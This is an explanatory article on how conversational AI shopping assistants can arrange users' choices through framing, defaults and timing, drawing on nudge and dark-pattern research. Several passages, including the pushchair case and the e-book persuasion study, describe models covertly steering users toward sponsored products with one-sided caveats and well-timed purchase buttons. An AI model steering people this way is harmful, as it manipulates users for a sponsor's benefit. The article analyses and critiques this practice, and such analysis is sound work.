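# Personalized choice architecture generated in real time by conversational AI

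## What does it mean for a chatbot to arrange someone's choices?

Choice architecture is how a choice is presented to someone: which options appear, in what order, with what wording, and at what moment. Shop shelves, ballot papers and pension forms all have a choice architecture. So does a chatbot that helps someone shop, save or invest, but it can write a new arrangement for each person and revise it after every reply. Such chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to text, and many people already shop with them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites figures of 30 to 45 percent for American consumers who use generative AI to research and compare products, and roughly 23 percent for those who made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

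Most of the terms for describing how a chatbot arranges someone's choices are older than the technology. "Choice architecture" and "nudge" come from behavioural economics, "dark pattern" from research on interface design, and "hypernudge" from legal scholarship.

### Choice architecture and nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the first two terms famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. In their standard example, which is invented, the director of food services for a city's schools discovers that what children eat depends on how the cafeterias display the food. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) lists her options: she could arrange the food for the children's benefit, arrange it at random, try to reproduce what the children would pick "on their own", maximize profit, or favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes. Because the children's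 picks depend on the display, it is unclear what they would choose without one, so even trying to reproduce their own picks may not be neutral. Thaler and Sunstein therefore claim, in an extract from *Nudge* that Thrive Global published as *The Cafeteria*, that no design is "neutral".

Chatbots can't be faulted merely for influencing people, because any answer to the question "which one should I buy?" has to put something first. Whom the arrangement serves is still an open question, and a chatbot with sponsored products closely resembles the cafeteria director who takes bribes.

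A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or materially changing incentives. Thaler and Sunstein add that it must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning chocolate cake is not, because a ban removes an option. Researchers disagree about how large the effects of nudges are on average.

The simplest way to arrange choices is by order. In the imaginary cafeteria, children take more food from the beginning or end of the line than from the middle.

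A default is the option that takes effect, or is easiest to accept, if a person does nothing more. When a magazine renews subscriptions automatically, many people keep paying for issues they do not read. Thaler and colleagues attribute this to "laziness, fear, and distraction", and expect a default to have more influence when it looks like a recommendation. Designers cannot avoid defaults altogether, because something has to happen when a person does nothing. But they can require people to choose before going further, as Illinois does by making drivers answer a question about organ donation when they renew a licence.

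Framing means describing the same option in different words or against a different comparison. Ethical Systems' summary of *Nudge* repeats the example of a doctor who can tell a patient either that ninety of a hundred people are alive after a treatment or that ten of a hundred are dead. The facts are the same, but patients are far more likely to consent when they hear the survival rate, according to a 1982 experiment that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites as a classic of the field.

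Timing matters because people decide differently at different moments. Gmail uses timing helpfully when it reminds users of a missing attachment just as they try to send a message that mentions one. In a grimmer case, Thaler and colleagues report that most men with prostate cancer choose between surgery, radiation and waiting in the same meeting where they learn the diagnosis.

### Dark patterns and hypernudges

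The definition of a nudge doesn't require good intentions. A restaurant can use bold type to nudge diners toward dishes that are about to spoil. When a business turns the design of a website or app against its customers, pushing them into decisions they would not otherwise make, researchers call the design a dark pattern. A familiar example is a false notice that a product has almost sold out, which The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentions among the tricks that the European Commission proposed to outlaw in November 2026.

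Many definitions add that the designer does this deliberately, a condition that fits language models badly. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, reviewed 28 studies and concluded that chatbots can behave like dark patterns without any malicious designer. In one of those studies, researchers gave language models neutral requests for a website, and the resulting sites consistently contained at least one deceptive element, such as an obscured way to opt out. A definition based on the effect on people's decisions avoids the problem of intent, but it requires some idea of what they would have decided otherwise. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), an American digital-rights group, synthesized hundreds of existing taxonomies into 37 dark patterns that could occur in a chatbot, including several that exploit the user's data and the chatbot's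 memory.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudge" for choice arrangements that update themselves, unlike a cafeteria line, which stays the same until someone rearranges it. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Motorists are free to ignore either, but the hump slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, whereas the navigation software recalculates its directions as soon as the driver misses a turn. Such software adjusts the choices it offers a person in response to what that person has just done. It also sends a record of the behaviour back to the company, which can use it elsewhere, and adjusts the choices again in light of trends among all its users. Yeung calls the result "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent", but the article is theoretical and does not measure that potency.

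In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, Mills (2022) argues that what is new to behavioural science is the arrangement of nudges into a system that changes "over time and in response to feedback". Mills lists four features of a hypernudge: personalization, real-time reconfiguration, predictive capacity and hiddenness. These features are not equally important, and personalization alone does not make a hypernudge. In one American programme, high-school students received text messages about a student-aid form, with different wording for those who had not begun, those who were halfway through and those who had finished. A short computer script could do this, and Mills declines to call it a hypernudge.

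Speed makes more of a difference. Google Maps changes its directions as the car moves, whereas the text messages changed at set intervals. Speed also helps prediction, because a system that adjusts constantly gets a new result to learn from with each adjustment, and it can add data about other people, such as a traffic jam ahead. Hiddenness is the weakest item on the list. Several experiments have found that ordinary nudges still work on people who know about them, and Mills knew of no experiment that had tested this with hypernudges.

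The best observation in Mills's article is that "hypernudges follow." A driver who ignores Google Maps keeps getting new instructions until they comply or switch the software off, whereas taking one speed hump too fast doesn't cause another to appear. Mills calls this the burden of avoidance. It is hard to reconcile with the rule that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, since each prompt may take almost no effort to refuse while the whole series wears a person down. Users also bear the burdens of understanding a system whose inputs keep changing and of being subjects in the constant experiments the company runs to improve it.

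Taken together, Yeung's and Mills's accounts describe a hypernudge as a nudge that is personalized, updated in real time from data about the person, and hard for that person to see.

### What separates a chatbot from a web page or a feed

Speed and personalization cannot be all that sets a chatbot apart, because Facebook's news feed was a stock example of a hypernudge before chatbots became common. The more lasting differences are in the chatbot's text. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) base the distinction partly on speed and personalization, arguing that ranked lists learn from a customer's past behaviour but not within a single session. This underrates modern feeds, which, according to Mills, respond at once to what a user does or fails to do.

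*Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) contrasts systems such as feeds, which mainly filter and rank existing content, with generative ones, which can compose new content for an individual user. An ordinary web shop shows every visitor the same description of a product, but a chatbot can adapt the description to each customer. It can mention stairs to a customer who lives on the fourth floor, describe the product differently to one who goes running, and drop the point about stairs when the first customer mentions a lift.

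A chatbot also asks questions. *Cleo* (2026) describes conversational commerce as imitating the human shop assistant, who finds out what customers need before recommending anything. A feed has to infer from clicks that someone is in a hurry, whereas a user can simply tell a chatbot. Werner and colleagues use an invented dialogue to show how such answers can help a seller nudge a customer through friendly conversation. A customer wants a leather bag. The assistant praises a fabric bag that costs slightly more, asks whether the customer carries a laptop, and uses the answer to propose a matching sleeve. When the customer wants only the bag, the assistant mentions good reviews and a limited-time offer. The customer hesitates, the assistant offers a 10 percent discount, and the customer takes both.

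Chatbot users may also not know whether to expect advice or promotion. On a page of search results, people can scroll past the sponsored entries or install an ad blocker, because ads and answers appear in different places. Salvi and colleagues argue that this boundary "dissolves" in a chatbot. The model that answers the question also picks the products and describes them, so promotion and advice arrive in the same sentences. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) distinguishes a general-purpose assistant, whose job is to help the user reach an informed decision, from a brand's own representative, whose job is to help the merchant sell. Both can run on the same model and write in the same helpful tone.

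Human salespeople do much of this too, and Thaler and Sunstein counted them among the choice architects from the start. Werner and colleagues see the difference as one of scale, because a chatbot could influence millions of customers at once, each in a separate conversation.

Arranging someone's choices doesn't have to work against them. Dialogue can help people put vague wishes into words and navigate a large catalogue. An essay from Bocconi University calls an assistant that looks for someone's ideal restaurant "a powerful ally", then raises the question of whether a company that depends on advertising would rather show the best restaurant or the one that paid the most.

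### A pushchair for under €300

In a hypothetical case, a tired parent asks an online shop's assistant for a pushchair under €300. The assistant's memory shows from an earlier conversation that the baby is due in three weeks. A manufacturer pays the shop to promote a pushchair that costs €289.

The shop is the chatbot's operator, the business that deploys it and sets its instructions. Those instructions are the system prompt, which the language model receives with the conversation but the user normally does not see.

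In this case the system prompt instructs the model to favour the €289 pushchair and to say nothing false, and the model does both. It describes the €289 pushchair warmly and gives each rival a decent description followed by a caveat, such as its weight on stairs or a brake that some parents find stiff. After a few messages the parent writes that they are exhausted. The model replies that they can settle the matter right now, and a button appears that buys the €289 pushchair with one click.

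The caveats frame the choice in favour of the €289 pushchair, because it is the only one that gets none. Every caveat may be true, and a careful buyer would want to hear them.

The button works like a default, although it doesn't meet the definition used by Thaler and colleagues, for whom a default is whatever happens if the chooser does nothing. A parent who closes the window gets no pushchair at all. But choosing the button's option takes a single click, while choosing any other takes another round of reading, and defaults get their power from people's tendency to take the easiest option. Timing is also part of the arrangement, since the button appears directly after the parent has admitted to exhaustion. A web page could have offered the same button, but not in response to that admission.

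Salvi and colleagues observed one-sided caveats when they instructed five leading language models to promote randomly chosen e-books. The models attached warnings and reservations to the other books, a behavior the researchers call "active hedging". Without the instruction to persuade, the models' descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books did not differ in their language.

The shop's assistant is nudging by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, because the rival pushchairs stay on sale at the same prices and the parent can say no. It is also hypernudging, because it responds within seconds to what this parent writes, and the parent cannot see the payment or the system prompt. Steering means moving a user toward an option someone else chose, whether or not it is good for the user, so the assistant is also steering, even if the €289 pushchair is excellent.

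The assistant may also be manipulating the parent, depending on which of several competing definitions of manipulation one accepts. Whether the conversation is a dark pattern depends on what the parent would have bought otherwise. The transcript doesn't show this, since it contains only true sentences and a purchase. Researchers would have to compare parents who had this kind of conversation with similar parents who got an even-handed description of every pushchair.

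## How does a language model build framing, defaults and timing during a conversation?

A language model writes each reply from the text it receives, with no separate setting for framing, defaults or timing. In a shopping chatbot, that text can include the operator's system prompt, stored facts about the user, the conversation so far and the results of a product search. The choice architecture consists of the reply's wording and the buttons and product cards that the shop's software displays with it.

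### One turn, step by step

The system prompt sets the model's goal. In an e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues marked a random fifth of a real Kindle catalogue as sponsored without telling participants. Some participants then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them to take a sponsored book.

Memory and the conversation give the model facts about the user, such as a budget, a deadline or a dislike of long novels. These facts determine which arguments the model can use later and when. For example, an assistant that knows a baby is due in three weeks can bring up shipping times.

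A large catalogue doesn't fit into a prompt, so the model writes a query and a search tool returns a batch of candidates. The model can't offer a product that the search misses, however well it would have suited the user. The user may never see the query.

Sellers influence this step too, because they write the listings that the model reads. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* analysed more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, and measured how much a listing's text helps predict whether an AI agent will select the product. After ChatGPT's release, this measure rose by 0.143 bits, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change. The data are observational, and sellers may simply have imitated successful listings. Either way, the model receives listings whose wording already affects its selection.

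The model picks a few of the candidates, and these become the user's menu. Their order determines how prominent each one is, and the model's descriptions frame them. Salvi and colleagues' experiment separated the effect of order from that of wording, and found a small effect for order and a much larger one for the model's wording. When sponsored books merely came first in a swipeable row, with their original descriptions, 26.8 percent of participants chose one, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. When the model was also instructed to persuade, 61.2 percent did.

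Finally, the model recommends one option, which works as a default, and chooses a question to ask. The question affects when the user decides and often what they consider. "Shall I order it?" prompts the user to decide now, whereas "Do you want something you can finish in a weekend?" postpones the decision and leads the user to compare options by length. The user's answer becomes part of the conversation, so the model has more information for its next turn.

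### Why a recommendation works as a default

A pre-filled basket is a default in the strict sense, because the product stays there until the user takes it out. A recommendation in words is more like the one-click button in the pushchair example, because the user can accept it just by saying "yes", while any other answer reopens the comparison.

Defaults influence people partly because changing them takes effort, but also because a default can be implicit advice from whoever set it. Experiments by McKenzie (2021) suggest that people can set defaults well when they want to influence someone, so it can be reasonable to treat a default as a hint.

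*Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2023) studied defaults and suggestions with a game. The player sees how many points each kind of prize is worth and must choose a basket of prizes, but the contents of the baskets are hidden in a table. According to *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), the player loses two points for each cell uncovered, and half the rounds open with an offer of one basket, which the player can accept or decline.

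In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), people playing a game chose the basket with the most prizes in total 88 percent of the time when it was the default and 51 percent of the time when it was unmarked. They earned 175 points with the default and 161 without it, because that basket was usually a decent choice.

Another version of the game only suggested a basket, chosen at random. People followed the suggestion 35 percent of the time when it came before their first choice and 25 percent when it came after. Early suggestions were no better than late ones, so timing alone seems to have made them more persuasive. However, thirty points were worth only one cent, and people may choose more carefully when more money is at stake, as with a pension.

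Cherep and colleagues also had AI agents play. GPT-4o and several other models accepted the default every time, while stronger reasoning models such as GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people. A chatbot that runs on a weaker model could therefore uncritically accept a default from a search tool and pass it on to its user.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* formalizes nudging with Bayesian persuasion, an economic model in which the person receiving advice knows how the adviser selects it and can therefore judge whether to follow it. Suppose that 30 of a shop's 100 products suit a certain buyer, who will buy anything that has at least an even chance of being suitable. The shop's assistant recommends those 30 and 30 unsuitable ones, so half of its recommendations are right. A buyer who knows this rule still accepts them all, and the shop can sell 60 products instead of 30. A chatbot user who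 cannot see the system prompt, and who trusts the assistant to recommend only suitable products, would buy all 100 if the assistant recommended them.

### A simple model of choice

A standard formula shows how these separate influences combine. Give each product *i* a score *u*ᵢ for how attractive it looks to the user at the moment of choice. The probability that the user picks it is

P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)

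where exp(*u*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *u*, and the sum runs over all the products on offer. Economists call this the multinomial logit model.

With five equally attractive products, each has a 20 percent probability of being chosen. If the chatbot raises one product's score by 1, that product's probability becomes 2.718 / (2.718 + 4), or about 40 percent. If it instead lowers the four rivals' scores by 1, each rival contributes 0.368 to the sum, and the product's probability becomes 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.368), again about 40 percent. The results match because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

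Faint praise of the rivals can therefore work as well as warm praise of the promoted product. This helps explain why the "active hedging" that Salvi and colleagues observed is useful to a seller. A user wary of hype would check the description of the sponsored book and might find nothing wrong.

The same formula covers other parts of the choice architecture. Cutting the list from five products to three raises each remaining product's probability to 33 percent when their scores are equal, and adding a point to one of the three raises its probability to 58 percent. A default makes every alternative harder to choose, which is equivalent to lowering their scores. If sponsored and other books in the e-book experiment were equally attractive to begin with, the formula implies that placement alone added about 0.4 points to a sponsored book's score, and placement with persuasion added about 1.8.

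Praise and faint praise are no longer equivalent when the user can leave without buying. The table below adds leaving as a sixth option, initially as attractive as each product.

| | Must buy: picks promoted product | Can leave: picks promoted product | Can leave: buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Promoted product raised by 1 | 40% | 35% | 13% |
| Four rivals lowered by 1 | 40% | 29% | 29% |

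Criticizing rival products sends customers away, so a shop that earns money on every sale has a reason to limit it. A manufacturer that pays for promotion doesn't share the shop's loss. Participants in the study by Salvi and colleagues had to select a book, so their choices correspond to the first column of figures.

The formula simplifies by treating options as unrelated, so adding a near-copy of one product takes the same proportion of customers from every existing product. In reality, the copy would mostly compete with the original.

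### Learning from responses

A model can do everything described so far by following the same instructions for every customer, without learning which messages work. To learn this, engineers can use a contextual bandit, an algorithm named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide their coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. The algorithm faces the same choice among messages. It tries one, observes the response and updates its estimate of how well that message works for similar users.

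Suppose a shop has two ways of describing a product to customers who say they are in a hurry. "Our most popular" has led to 12 purchases in 100 attempts, and "arrives tomorrow" has led to 2 in 10. The second rate is higher but much less certain. A common method, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible success rate for each message based on its results so far, then sends the message with the higher draw. A message with few attempts has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is sent often enough to test it properly. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and the shop sends the better message more often. The shop can keep separate estimates for customers who are browsing at leisure.

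*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a 30-day study of a system that combines a bandit algorithm with a language model. The 54 active participants reported how they were feeling and what was going on in their lives. The bandit picked one of four kinds of message: self-monitoring, the benefits of exercise, the downsides of inactivity, or comparison with others. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote the message to suit the participant, and the participant's response went back to the bandit.

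Although the bandit is called "contextual", a participant's circumstances cannot change which of the four kinds of message scores highest in its published formula, because they add the same amount to every kind's predicted score. Only the language model fitted the message to the day's circumstances. To match the kind of framing to the person, the formula would need an extra term that lets a warning affect a tired participant differently from a confident one, though such tailoring might not improve results.

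The algorithm optimizes whatever reward it is given. If the reward is a purchase, a message that sells someone an unsuitable pension gets the same reward as one that sells a good pension. If the reward is the user's benefit, the designers have to measure that benefit, which may take years to appear, while a purchase can be recorded immediately. Even Song and colleagues, who wanted to help people exercise, relied on participants' ratings of the messages, and a person can like a message without exercising.

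Developers already use commercial rewards to train language models to write advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Meta's AdLlama, a language model that engineers trained further against a reward model and then compared with an alternative in A/B tests. The objective in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) is to maximize the average of ctr(*y*) − ctr(*y*ₕᵤ), where ctr is clicks divided by page views, *y* is the generated text and *y*ₕᵤ is the text a human wrote for the same product. The reward in *RELATE* (2026) includes the conversion rate, which is the share of people who go on to do what the advertiser wants, along with the quality and diversity of the text.

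These systems work, but they write advertisements and don't hold conversations, and Song and colleagues' system sent one message a day. A sales assistant that updated its framing after every reply could use the same components, though this is a small extrapolation from the published work.

### Computing the best nudge

A bandit algorithm learns by trial and error which nudge works, but a designer with a good enough model of how people decide could calculate this in advance. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to test whether quantitative models steer choices better than psychological rules of thumb.

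*Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020), the forerunner of their 2023 paper, sets out a method for the calculation. It treats thinking as a series of small steps, each of which takes effort and improves the person's beliefs about the options. People stop when another step no longer seems worth the effort. A nudge makes some steps easier than others, as when a label puts the sugar content on the front of the packet.

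The method has four stages. The designer first models the decision, including the effort each mental step takes, and then lists the allowed changes. Next, the designer defines an objective, a formula that scores how desirable the resulting behaviour is. Finally, a computer searches for the change with the highest score.

The objective determines whose interests the nudge serves. It can be the probability that the person picks a particular option, the expected value to the person of whatever they pick, or that value minus the effort of deciding. The rest of the method stays the same. Callaway and colleagues note that when the goal is to get a target option chosen, the computer will make it easy to learn whatever makes the target look good or its competitors look bad. A chatbot can do this by volunteering those facts and leaving others for the user to ask about.

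The researchers chose the third objective for their own experiment. The 150 participants chose between six gambles whose payoffs were partly covered, and paid a point for each click toward uncovering a payoff. In every round they took six points off the cost of uncovering payoffs, either at random or where the computer had calculated that the discount would help most. With the calculated discounts, participants made better choices and spent slightly less on clicks. They earned an average of 89.66 points, compared with 81.55 with the random discounts.

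The 2023 paper applied the approach to the basket game, this time by uncovering six cells at the start of each round. Cherep and colleagues report that people earned 163 points when all six cells were random, 170 when three of them showed the most extreme values, and 175 when the computer calculated which three to uncover. The simple rule of showing extreme values thus captured more than half of the gain from the full calculation.

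Both papers tested the method in games in which players' clicks show their thinking. A shop would have to infer its customers' mental steps from their behaviour, although Callaway and colleagues expect that even a crude model might help. Both papers also leave out of the calculation what people infer from a nudge. For example, someone who guesses that a chatbot is volunteering facts for a sponsor's benefit may discount them.

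### An adaptive system with ethical checks

*Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) presents the design of a nudging system and a prototype that encourages households to save electricity. The software records clicks, hesitation, the time of day and facial expressions. A language model uses these signals to classify whether the user is thinking quickly or analytically, how ready they are to change their habits and how much attention they can spare. Further calls to the model pick one of 23 nudging strategies, write the message and adjust the font size, colours and charts. Each nudge comes with an explanation of why the user is seeing it.

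In the design, an ethics module outside this chain inspects every nudge before it reaches the user, and a fairness monitor looks for bias across all users. The researchers showed the plans to 13 software architects, whose ratings averaged 4.62 out of 5. One was glad that "ethics is not inside the nudge generator", because a separate check is easier to test and audit. Another worried that updating the language model could change how it classifies users without anyone noticing.

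The prototype departs from the plans on the point that the first architect praised. Its ethics module adds instructions to the language model's prompts, and its fairness monitor adds an instruction against discrimination to every call. The prototype therefore relies on the same model to write the nudge and to keep it lawful. An instruction may make a manipulative message less likely, but a separate inspection is needed to stop one that the model writes anyway.

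Fifteen people tried the prototype and rated its nudges 4.73 out of 5 on average for being helpful and appropriate. Facial-expression software scored their happiness at 0.00017 before a nudge and 0.00050 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both values are practically zero, though Santilli and colleagues count the increase as a positive emotional effect. The trial had no control group and did not test whether anyone used less electricity.

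It did not test the ethical safeguard either. The conditions for success required the ethics module to let acceptable nudges through, but not to catch unacceptable ones. In a shop's chatbot, the same company would write both the ethical instructions and the sales target, possibly in the same system prompt.

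## How strong are ordinary nudges, and which findings should carry over to chatbots?

Researchers have run hundreds of controlled experiments on nudges that involve no AI, such as changes to cafeteria layouts and pension forms. These results are the natural starting point for guessing how much a chatbot's framing, defaults and timing will influence people. But researchers disagree about the average effect, and some doubt that a single average is meaningful.

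### The dispute over the average

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate. Because the studies measure different things, such as calories or sign-ups, researchers convert each result to a common unit. One such unit, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the averages of the nudged and un-nudged groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. For a yes-or-no choice, multiplying *d* by about 1.8 gives the change in log odds, the unit of the scores in the choice formula above. A nudge with a *d* of 0.43 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 20 to 35 percent.

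That figure comes from Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, who pooled more than 200 studies. They first reported 0.45. According to *How effective is nudging? #3*, they later updated 50 effect sizes, removing a few that came from a retracted study. Even before the correction, they expected about 15 percent of nudges to backfire.

The main objection to the estimate is publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than studies that don't. Suppose a nudge truly raises sign-ups by 1 percentage point and twenty teams test it on small samples. By chance, some will find a gain of 6 points and others a loss of 4. If only the teams with large gains publish, the nudge will look much stronger in the literature than it is.

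Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for publication bias and got a *d* of 0.04. The data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one, so the analysis left open whether nudges work on average, although the title could be read as saying they don't. Using only the most precise estimate from each study gave a *d* of 0.11. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Mertens and colleagues accepted in their reply that the literature has a publication bias.

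Other critics doubt that a single average for all nudges is meaningful. *Meaningless Means #1* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2022) examines the largest and smallest effects on food choices. The largest, a *d* of 3.08, was the increase in how much pasta customers ate when a cafeteria served 50 percent more of it. The smallest came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Fewer people ordered them, as the experimenters had predicted, but the meta-analysis counted this as a nudge that backfired.

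Simmons and colleagues also reject the result for finance, where Maier and colleagues corrected the average effect from 0.23 to 0.00 and found no evidence that nudges differ in strength. If this were literally true, a default car-insurance policy would have exactly as little effect as a reminder of a promise to repay a loan. That is hard to believe, which is a reason not to conclude from this analysis that financial choices are immune to nudging.

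The corrections also depend on how true effects are assumed to be distributed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that both of the best-known reanalyses assume a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91 percent of the observed effects are positive, a bell curve centred near zero implies a great many unpublished failures. Perhaps most nudges instead have small effects and a few have large ones, in which case fewer failures are missing, but there is not enough data to tell which assumption is right. An alternative method, applied only to the positive results, gives a corrected average of 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60). This average is useful to someone who already knows that a nudge works in the intended direction, but a designer with an untested nudge also has to account for the chance that it fails.

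The average effects in newer and larger syntheses also shrink after correction for bias. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues that combined fourteen meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. Its average *d* was 0.27, and one correction for the inflated results of small studies cut this to 0.004, though such corrections can lower the estimate too much. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) included incentives and training as well as nudges, and its average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction.

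Preregistered studies help avoid the statistical argument because researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, which leaves less room for picking a flattering result. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, cite an average *d* of 0.23 for preregistered nudge studies, without further correction.

| Estimate of the average nudge | *d* | An option chosen by 20% would rise to |
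|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.43 | 35% |
| Hu and colleagues, before small-study correction | 0.27 | 29% |
| Preregistered studies | 0.23 | 28% |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected | 0.04 | 21% |

### What happened when governments used nudges

The surest way to avoid publication bias is to obtain every trial, published or not. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) did this in *RCTs to Scale* for two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. The units' 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the typical nudge was a reworded letter or email. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2 percent. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average gain was 8.7 points.

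Sample size explains much of the gap. The median nudge in the journals had 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The median nudge from the nudge units had about 10,000, enough to detect an effect of 0.8 points. More than four times as many journal papers had a best result just above the usual threshold for statistical significance as just below it. After correcting for this selection of significant results, DellaVigna and Linos estimated the journals' average effect at 3.2 points, with a large margin of error.

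The uncorrected average also depends partly on one study of bananas in a Swedish supermarket. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Simonsohn and colleagues traced the three largest effects to this study, and without it the journals' average drops to 6.4 points. A researcher dressed as an employee told shoppers, among other things, that organic bananas cost no more than the others, and the organic share of sales rose from 25 to 76 percent. The study compared sales with the previous week's, so the change may have had other causes. Despite this weakness, it is the closest trial in the set to a sales chatbot, because it tested a shop assistant who talked to customers.

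The academic trials also more often used face-to-face contact and changed the design of the choice itself. Without accounting for sample size, differences in the nudges and trials could explain two thirds of the gap. The 1.4-point estimate is therefore a good guide to the effect of government letters and emails, but a poor guide to defaults, which DellaVigna and Linos excluded, and an uncertain one to conversation.

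### Defaults and retirement saving

Defaults have a better record than most nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies and found an average *d* of 0.68, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 20 to 46 percent. Szaszi and colleagues, who expected little from most nudges, named defaults as an exception. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because Maier and colleagues' correction reduced the estimate for the broader category that contains defaults from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0.00 to 0.43.

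Researchers usually explain why defaults work in three ways. Two are the implied advice and saved effort described earlier, which they call endorsement and ease. The third is endowment, which means that people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternatives by what they would give up. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where a default worked through endorsement or endowment, and in consumer choices. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) adds selective attention, since people may pay more attention to the option already filled in.

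Even the effects of defaults vary a great deal. The 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues puts the effects in one default study between about 0.2 and 0.9 across eleven groups of participants. Szaszi and colleagues also note that 17 percent of default studies found no effect and 3.5 percent found a reversal. Among economists registering for a conference, 39 percent paid a carbon-offset fee when they had to opt in, and 44 percent paid it when they had to opt out.

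The main financial evidence on nudges concerns retirement saving. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of those hired under the new rule, 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of those hired the year before. Many kept the default contribution of 3 percent of pay, so the default may also have held some of them to a low rate of saving.

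Save More Tomorrow, a programme devised by Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi, aimed to raise low saving rates by asking employees to commit part of their future pay rises to savings. Mertens and colleagues cite an increase in the average saving rate from 3.5 to 13.6 percent among employees who joined. These employees had agreed to save more, so the figures do not show what the programme would achieve as a default for everyone.

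*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) tracked saving in nine company plans for longer than earlier studies and allowed for employees who change jobs, withdraw their balances or opt out of automatic contribution increases. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6 percent of income, and automatic increases added about 0.3 percent. Only 40 percent of employees with the automatic increase accepted it on the first date it was due.

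The two sets of findings are compatible. A default can determine whether someone enrols, but their pension depends on years of later choices, many of them made when the default no longer applies. An experiment that measures only the initial click would miss the effect of those later choices.

### Dark patterns on web pages

Most nudge trials promote something the organizers consider good for people. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested the opposite case by offering American adults a dubious data-protection service during an online survey. The offer was fictitious, but participants were led to believe it was real. When they could simply accept or decline, 11.3 percent accepted.

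A mild design marked acceptance as "recommended" and put refusal behind a button for other options, which raised acceptance to 25.8 percent. An aggressive design, which also made people who tried to refuse sit through screens about identity theft, raised it to 41.9 percent. On the scale used in the meta-analyses, these effects are roughly 0.55 and 0.96, well above most estimates for the average nudge.

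The mild design may be better for a business because, unlike the aggressive one, it didn't make people angry. It worked especially well on people with less education. Raising the price of the service made little difference to how many people accepted it.

A second experiment tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Loaded language and claims about popularity had moderate effects, and telling people to act now did not increase acceptance.

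### Framing and timing

Framing can have large effects in hypothetical problems. In one by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. The certain outcome was preferred by 72 percent of participants when it was described as 200 people being saved, but by 22 percent when it was described as 400 people dying. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 36 groups and found an effect about half as large.

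The evidence is weaker outside the laboratory. Mertens and colleagues group reframing with simpler information, labels and comparisons with other people, and Maier and colleagues' correction lowered the average effect for that category from 0.25 to 0.00. In a trial with more than 600,000 American households, letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' had a real but small effect, reducing consumption by about 2 percent. Changing how much effort a choice takes may have a larger effect than changing how it is described. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a meta-analysis on healthy eating in which easier access to healthy food had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics.

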